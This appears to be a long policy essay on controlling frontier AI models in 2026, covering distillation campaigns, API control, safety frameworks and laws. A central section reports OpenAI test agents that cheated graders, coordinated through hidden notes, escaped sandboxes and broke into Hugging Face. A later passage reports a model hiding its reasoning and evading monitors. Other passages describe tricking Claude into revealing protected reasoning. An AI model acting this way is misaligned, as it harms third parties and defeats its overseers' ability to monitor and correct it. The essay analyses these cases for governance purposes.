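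As with the espionage campaign, each request could look harmless on its own, so Anthropic had to connect the accounts. Variations of a single request, such as one for a careful data analysis, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and Anthropic used account information to trace them to particular researchers there. The information from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies that had seen the same behaviour confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

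In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 28 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. By September, Anthropic had much higher figures and had named seven companies.

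| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Trained its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and saved answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned Claude's reasoning |
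| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

Anthropic gave no new totals for MiniMax, which had set up a reseller through a shell company, or for SenseTime, which had bought saved conversations from data vendors. The figures in the table cover different periods and may not separate the companies perfectly, because some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

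The companies especially wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, because this text can be used to train another model to reach a result. Anthropic tries to protect the reasoning by returning a coded reference in its place. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to convert the reference back into the full reasoning.

Some of Moonshot's customers were talking to Claude without knowing it. One of them, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance camera records and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. The customer thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi, but because of Moonshot's copying, Anthropic, an American company, could see the request.

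### The replies from China

The US government has made similar accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a joint warning of 8 September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

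None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and the six that the agencies named did not immediately respond to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, according to the Associated Press (2026). It said that distillation was common practice among AI companies, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry had answered an accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the same way in July, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

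The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic objects to copying a competitor's model through false accounts, against the terms of use. A general denial does not explain the shared payments or the links to named staff. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it would benefit commercially from restrictions on these rivals. Its evidence is detailed enough to make large-scale copying credible, but does not establish how much of the Chinese models' progress came from Claude rather than their developers' own work.

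### Why a ban recovers nothing

Closing an account stops it from collecting more answers, but Anthropic can't delete the answers already saved on another company's computers. Once that company has trained a new model on them, Anthropic can't remove their influence from the model's weights either.

A ban therefore has to come early. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would match the February disclosure's total for all three companies in less than six days. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Resellers also replace banned accounts, and one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

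Besides detecting copiers and checking identities, Anthropic has made Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 new API accounts cannot change earlier parts of a conversation to trick the model into revealing the full version. Unlike a ban, these measures reduce what a copier gets from each exchange. They presumably also make it harder for honest customers to see how Claude reached an answer.

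Z.ai's experience suggests that safeguards can work on one model and still fail to contain an ability. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff switched to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. By Anthropic's account, they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic did not show how much the copied answers contributed to GLM-5.3, but the model's careful staged release is less reassuring because Z.ai tested for dangerous abilities after apparently trying to acquire some of them.

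The copied model lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. A filter that blocks every dangerous question would not prevent this. If the copier then publishes its weights, an ability the original developer chose to keep behind an API becomes available to everyone.

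Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more optimistic in April. He argued that copied abilities may not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that relies on copying may fall behind on future models, but the model it has already trained will not get worse.

Anthropic has also asked lawmakers to penalise companies that copy its models. Penalties might deter future campaigns, but they would not undo copying that has already happened. Lawfare considers action against specific companies more promising than trying to suppress the profitable grey market in access, but notes that the wider trade relationship between the US and China complicates such action. In June the administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade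 blacklist.

### How long API control lasts

A developer controls an ability through its API only until other people can get the same ability elsewhere. Let L be the number of months from the served model's release until somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent, and let s again be the share of blocked misuse that moves to it. If harm starts at release and the developer corrects it before the equivalent appears, the expected harm is

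p · h · [(d + c) + (1 − e)(L − d − c) + (1 − e(1 − s))(T − L)].

The three parts cover the time before the correction, the time when it works fully, and the time after an equivalent is available. The table uses the invented values from earlier for quick detection and strong correction (p = 0.1, h = 10, T = 24, d = 2, c = 1, e = 0.8).

| Open-weight equivalent appears after | Harm if all blocked misuse moves (s = 1) | Harm if half moves (s = 0.5) |
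|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 20.8 | 14 |
| 12 months | 16.8 | 12 |
| 22 months | 8.8 | 8 |
| Not within 24 months | 7.2 | 7.2 |

If an equivalent model appears after seven months and substitutes completely for the served one, serving the model prevents only 3.2 of the 24 units of harm that final release would cause. If the developer also takes a year to notice the harm, serving prevents none of it, because the equivalent is available before the correction. Sometimes there is no delay before an equivalent appears. When the government had Fable 5 withdrawn, other models could already produce the results in Amazon's report.

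Published models probably won't replace served models completely. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, and many people seem to prefer a served model even when they have alternatives. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent customers' requests to Claude although they had models of their own. Anthropic also found a researcher who hid behind American servers for several weeks while using two of its weaker models to plan work on a dangerous form of bird flu. As long as such people keep using served models, developers can detect and stop some of them.

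But well-funded groups can most easily run an open-weight model themselves, and they are among those able to do the most damage. For them, s may be close to 1 soon after an equivalent open model appears. API control would then limit what they can do for about seven months on the average estimate, and perhaps for close to two years on tasks where open models are furthest behind.

That time helps more if defenders use it to repair flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did, because the flaws stay repaired after attackers get an equally capable open-weight model. It helps much less against fake news articles, for which there is no comparable repair.

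## Risks before release: OpenAI's paused training in 2026

A model can also do harm while its developer is still training and testing it. Controls on release come too late to prevent that harm, and they never apply to a model the developer keeps for itself. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until late August.

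### METR's argument of January 2025

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues for earlier controls in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argues that testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

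Before a model is released, somebody might steal its weights, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to a machine outside the company's control. If staff have already been using the model for months, a test just before release is too late to prevent any harm the model did in that time.

METR also compares how far a developer can undo each step. Closing an API ends misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends misuse by staff. But after a developer stops a training run, the weights already produced can still be stolen.

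METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public how they manage these risks, even for models they have not released. It points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong precautions long before anyone uses the work.

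### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The July incident was the escape that Perez describes, involving some 1,200 agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access, though it could install software through an internal service. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

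The table gives the main events from that report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for one another in the software service, then use it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of the service | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
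| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by the agents crashes the service | OpenAI closes the holes it knows about, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a new route | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the test and connects it with the intrusion |
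| 25 July | – | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

The agents began by trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Most had already obtained the answer that the grading software required by cheating. But they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's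 version of the test had no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's training had encouraged this behaviour. In earlier runs, agents had sometimes earned rewards after copying a hidden answer or probing their surroundings for a way round a broken tool, and they did so more often as training went on. Agents also influenced one another, much as they did in Vaid's experiments. One agent reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some other agents refused to take part.

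This incident was less sinister than METR's examples of sabotage and escape, since the agents were pursuing a score as OpenAI had told them to. It was still a real intrusion for Hugging Face. A rule about release could not have prevented it, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible.

### Control without customers

A developer can monitor a model used internally, limit the tools and networks it can reach, and stop it, just as it can with a model served through an API. But a model used internally has no customers to notice its failures. Feedback from users helped OpenAI recognise GPT-4o's flattery, and Amazon's researchers reported the gap in Fable 5's filters. Nobody outside OpenAI could see the agents' notes. Some OpenAI staff saw them in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not understand what they meant. In June, two weeks before the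 break-in, on-call staff traced the security alert to the hacking test and let the test continue.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first outsider to notice the intrusion, and announced it four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. OpenAI took nine days to detect the problem if counted from the first break-in on 11 July, or almost eight weeks if counted from the first signs in May.

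OpenAI's first correction had very little effect, and agents found a new route to the internet within two days of the rebuild. OpenAI had repaired the software service but not the model. The model had trained during the weeks when the notes and the internet were available, and had presumably learned to look for both.

Stopping the model completely also took time. OpenAI ended the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July but did not stop all work with the research model until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family. Anthropic, by comparison, had cut off Fable 5's users in under five hours. A public service can be closed at one point, whereas researchers may be running copies of an internal model in many separate experiments. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt such work across the company.

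The agents in the test also had fewer safeguards than customers' agents do. OpenAI later found that adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack nearby systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests involved in the incident. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This probably overstates how well they would detect future failures, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the incident, and the next failure may look different.

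Internal control worked better with another research model, which OpenAI had trained to work on hard problems for long periods. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) identifies it as the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then let a limited group use it again.

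This example complicates METR's advice to test before widespread internal use, because some faults seem to appear only when people use a model for real work. The advice still allows a small, closely watched trial, which is in effect a staged release inside the company. But the safety of such a trial depends on monitoring and sandboxing, and in July both had failed in another part of OpenAI.

### The pause in training

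OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when a user gives it only a broad goal.

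OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But a different internal model from the same family had used material left by the other agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service on 19 July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company stopped. Right after the incident, OpenAI halted research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold longer while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. OpenAI therefore slowed the growth of its models but did not stop research altogether.

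OpenAI used the pause partly to isolate its research systems. Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also separated the riskier work from the internet so that taking over one service should no longer give an agent a way out, as it did for the agents in July. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until staff could move it to the new systems, and safety and alignment research moved first.

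The other main change was monitoring. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which check the model's reasoning and actions for data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the staff on duty then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

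That last rule may matter more than the speed, since it makes doubt a reason to stop. In June, the on-call staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it.

Thirty minutes would still be too slow for some steps of the July attack. According to the technical report's timeline, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first got one of the company's servers to disclose its internal settings. Monitoring therefore has to catch the preparations, which took days in July.

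OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. That is a considerable amount for a company short of processors, and a rival that skips monitoring can use the same computing for its next model. The total grows as monitoring covers more activity, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools.

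OpenAI also lost time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had ever committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI, and in February it had removed an earlier pledge to pause from its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By then, however, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

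### Astra's release

OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, two days after it published its technical report. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the run once its new safety and security requirements were in place, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI wrote those requirements itself and judged when it had met them.

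The same 1 September post confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were now strong enough and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

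OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two changes that make the controls on internal and public use more alike. A model like Astra now has to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as OpenAI intends, before OpenAI's own staff may use it. METR had asked for this kind of requirement. Customers' agents also now run under monitoring that resembles the internal system and can stop unauthorised actions.

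The evidence about Astra is mixed. OpenAI rebuilt the conditions of the July incident in a simulation with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But a company is naturally best at testing for the kind of accident it has just had. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

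Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage undetected, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that it found this evasion mostly by instructing the model to hide. In the earlier formula, Astra may have a lower p, the chance that the model causes harm, and a longer d, the time OpenAI would need to notice. A good record during monitoring is weaker evidence that such a model is safe, because the monitors may have missed something.

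### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November the debate had shifted to models stronger than Astra. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

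The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a large or small share of either company's staff. But their account of models that hide their reasoning fits what OpenAI had published about Astra.

Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

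Anthropic had already kept a model for internal use. Its August risk report described this unreleased "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for programming, agent work and data production, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions. In the risk report, the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

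Keeping a model inside the company prevents a great deal of misuse, since criminals can't open accounts to use it and competitors can't collect its answers. Release increases the number of people who might misuse the model from a few thousand employees to hundreds of millions of customers, some of whom will be hostile. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime through an API or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and calls such testing probably necessary, though not sufficient.

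A test before release cannot prevent harm from earlier internal use. Suppose, using an invented split, that 6 of the 24 units of expected harm in the earlier example would come from internal use and 18 from use after release. A test before release that catches half of all dangerous models prevents 9 units. The same test before internal use prevents 12, provided that it works as well at that stage. If the company never releases the model, only the 6 units from internal use remain, and the release test prevents none of them. Testing late matters less when customers' use accounts for more of the harm.

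Customers are probably the larger danger when the harm is misuse, such as fraud, propaganda or help with a weapon. But for harm that agents cause on their own, the riskiest period may well come before release, because the number of users matters less than how long the agents run, what they can reach and which safeguards are on. In July, OpenAI's test agents had weaker safeguards than its customers' agents and were working on tasks that may have been impossible. If the safeguards in OpenAI's products make such an attack 100 times less likely, customers would have to run about 100 times as many tasks with the same incentive to attack to produce as many attacks. They probably don't, because few customers pay for agents to spend days on impossible hacks.

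A company that does not release a model keeps its benefits to itself. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills also reports that some people want the companies to sell products built with their strongest models without giving customers the models themselves. The public would then get some of the benefits, but a few companies would decide alone how to use the most capable AI systems, one of the dangers METR described.

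Outsiders would also find it harder to check the companies' judgement, because they could not repeat a test on such a model. Anthropic had done this with its competitors' models, by giving them Amazon's prompts. Anthropic itself was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities.

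## Which duties attach to release and which continue

Every safety rule for AI models needs a trigger, an event that puts its duties into effect. The trigger may be the start of training, the first use by staff, a release, an update, an accident, or the passing of six months. The choice matters because a rule triggered by release would not have covered the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

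Developers wrote the first such rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle severe risks and what safeguards it will require. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and note that California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks for their laws.

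### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so it reserves the framework for harms that a later correction would not prevent or undo. Other policies cover slower harms. OpenAI updated the framework nine days before it began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o, and flattery was not among the tracked abilities.

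Each ability has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases such a model. A model is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough at this level.

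A model rated High in hacking also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. One rated High in AI research needs only tighter security, presumably because the danger comes mostly from what the developer itself does with the model. OpenAI must reassess an existing model if it publishes the weights, allows fine-tuning or adds a major feature that makes the earlier assessment out of date. Ordinary updates require reassessment only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

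At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model, management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. To justify a release, staff may argue that monitoring will catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. A release justified this way depends on how well OpenAI monitors its users for as long as it offers the model. But if evidence later suggests that a safeguard is failing, OpenAI's framework commits the company only to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguard. It sets no condition under which the company must withdraw the model.

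AI Lab Watch's April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new version clearer than the old one but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

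Astra was the first model to reach the upper threshold. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before that happened. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after warning that Astra might be Critical. By then OpenAI was letting some work on Astra continue under its new security requirements. This complied with the instruction to halt only if those requirements count as the missing standard. OpenAI evidently thought they did, and it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

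The threshold slowed OpenAI down, and the company strengthened the model in the meantime. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one such request in twelve for the classifiers and monitoring to catch after release.

OpenAI has since moved more of its rules to earlier stages. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument required in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treated that as a distant goal and was still working on a framework to make the practice official. In November, *Managing frontier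 AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

### Anthropic's reports in place of a pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each level required. They committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

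Anthropic's main justification was that the total danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one company pauses while the others carry on, it falls behind, loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models, and leaves the lead to companies that may be less careful. Anthropic also argued that the old rule discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Any developer that judges for itself whether its model has reached a threshold has the same incentive, including OpenAI.

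Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its present protections, such as classifiers and access controls, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It now only recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same.

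Anthropic's main continuing duty is to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, plus any internal models it decides could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Unlike a system card, it estimates the overall risk and explains why Anthropic went ahead. A separate roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments". In April, Anthropic (2026) recorded that it had met two of them. One was to produce an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic finished that report about two months before it began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

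Williams and Freund, who wrote in their own names for the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was the loss of Anthropic's public commitment to pause. Under that commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought heavy criticism and perhaps government action, and pausing would have convinced outsiders that the danger was serious. They do not expect the same effect from a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

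On the other hand, they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. They also value the reports for covering internal models and giving reasons for each decision, which they say no other frontier developer does in a structured way.

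That is a fair assessment compared with how Anthropic would probably have applied the old policy. Compared with the policy as written, the loss is larger, because outsiders can no longer accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise if it carries on despite an unacceptable risk. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but it could already do so before it had any policy.

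Williams and Freund also criticize Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to remove from the published reports. Version 3.0 required an outside review only for an extremely capable model whose report Anthropic had heavily redacted. Version 3.2 improved on this at the end of April by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. The Trust is separate from Anthropic's management and elects some of the company's directors.

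Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind makes its main decision at release. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, requires an approved safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". It also extends safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### What the law requires in December 2026

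The EU's AI Act has the widest range of triggers. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the first duty can arise well before release. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

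A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put the model on the European market, then monitor the model and keep the report up to date. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days and other serious incidents within longer limits of up to 15 days, depending on the type.

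The Code also allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the signatory finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, if necessary by withdrawing the model. Anthropic is therefore still committed in Europe not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, even though it removed similar language from its own policy. However, the developer writes the criteria for what is acceptable.

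If a developer's judgement proves poor, Article 93 of the act allows the Commission to require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

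California also requires developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But no state agency can stop a release or order a recall. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) presents it as applying parts of the Preparedness Framework to the law. Under the new document, a risk is severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the one OpenAI chose for itself in the Preparedness Framework. The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had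 removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, on the grounds that the likely harm did not meet its definition of severe.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may handle manipulation better than testing beforehand. The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns support this view, since a test cannot reveal that a future customer will set up a fake think tank. A law that applied only at release would apply too early to address this kind of risk.

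The same document describes how OpenAI will keep its reports current. OpenAI may need to reassess a model after a major change in its abilities, a riskier use or a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model, or if a more capable one is due within a month. The last exception could apply fairly often, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

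Keeping two documents also affects which promises are legally enforceable. California requires a company to follow its published legal framework, and OpenAI has named the May document as that framework. The May document describes the highest level of hacking ability in the same words as the Preparedness Framework, but it does not repeat the instruction to halt development. OpenAI could presumably break that instruction without violating California's requirement. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties. This arrangement lets companies promise more in their own policies than they would accept as legal obligations, but it leaves some of their strongest promises without legal force.

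New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, left disclosure duties in place and brought the act close to California's law, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

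The federal government asks for less. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. In a staged release, the usefulness of that access depends on which stage counts as the release. With GPT-5.6, access 30 days before the limited preview would have let officials test the model before any customer used it, whereas the 30 days before the general launch would have included the whole preview.

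### A wait before the next model

In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed binding rules in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The rules would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

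The wait is unusual because it would delay only the internal use of the strong model that could accelerate AI development beyond what people can check. It would not delay the model's training or, by itself, its sale to customers. A release gate does not affect this internal use, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to begin it on the first day.

Sixty days is a sensible minimum wait, because OpenAI took almost eight weeks after the first warning signs to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. But waiting only helps if people use the time to examine the model. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "much stronger", and Anthropic's most concrete tests can no longer measure that.

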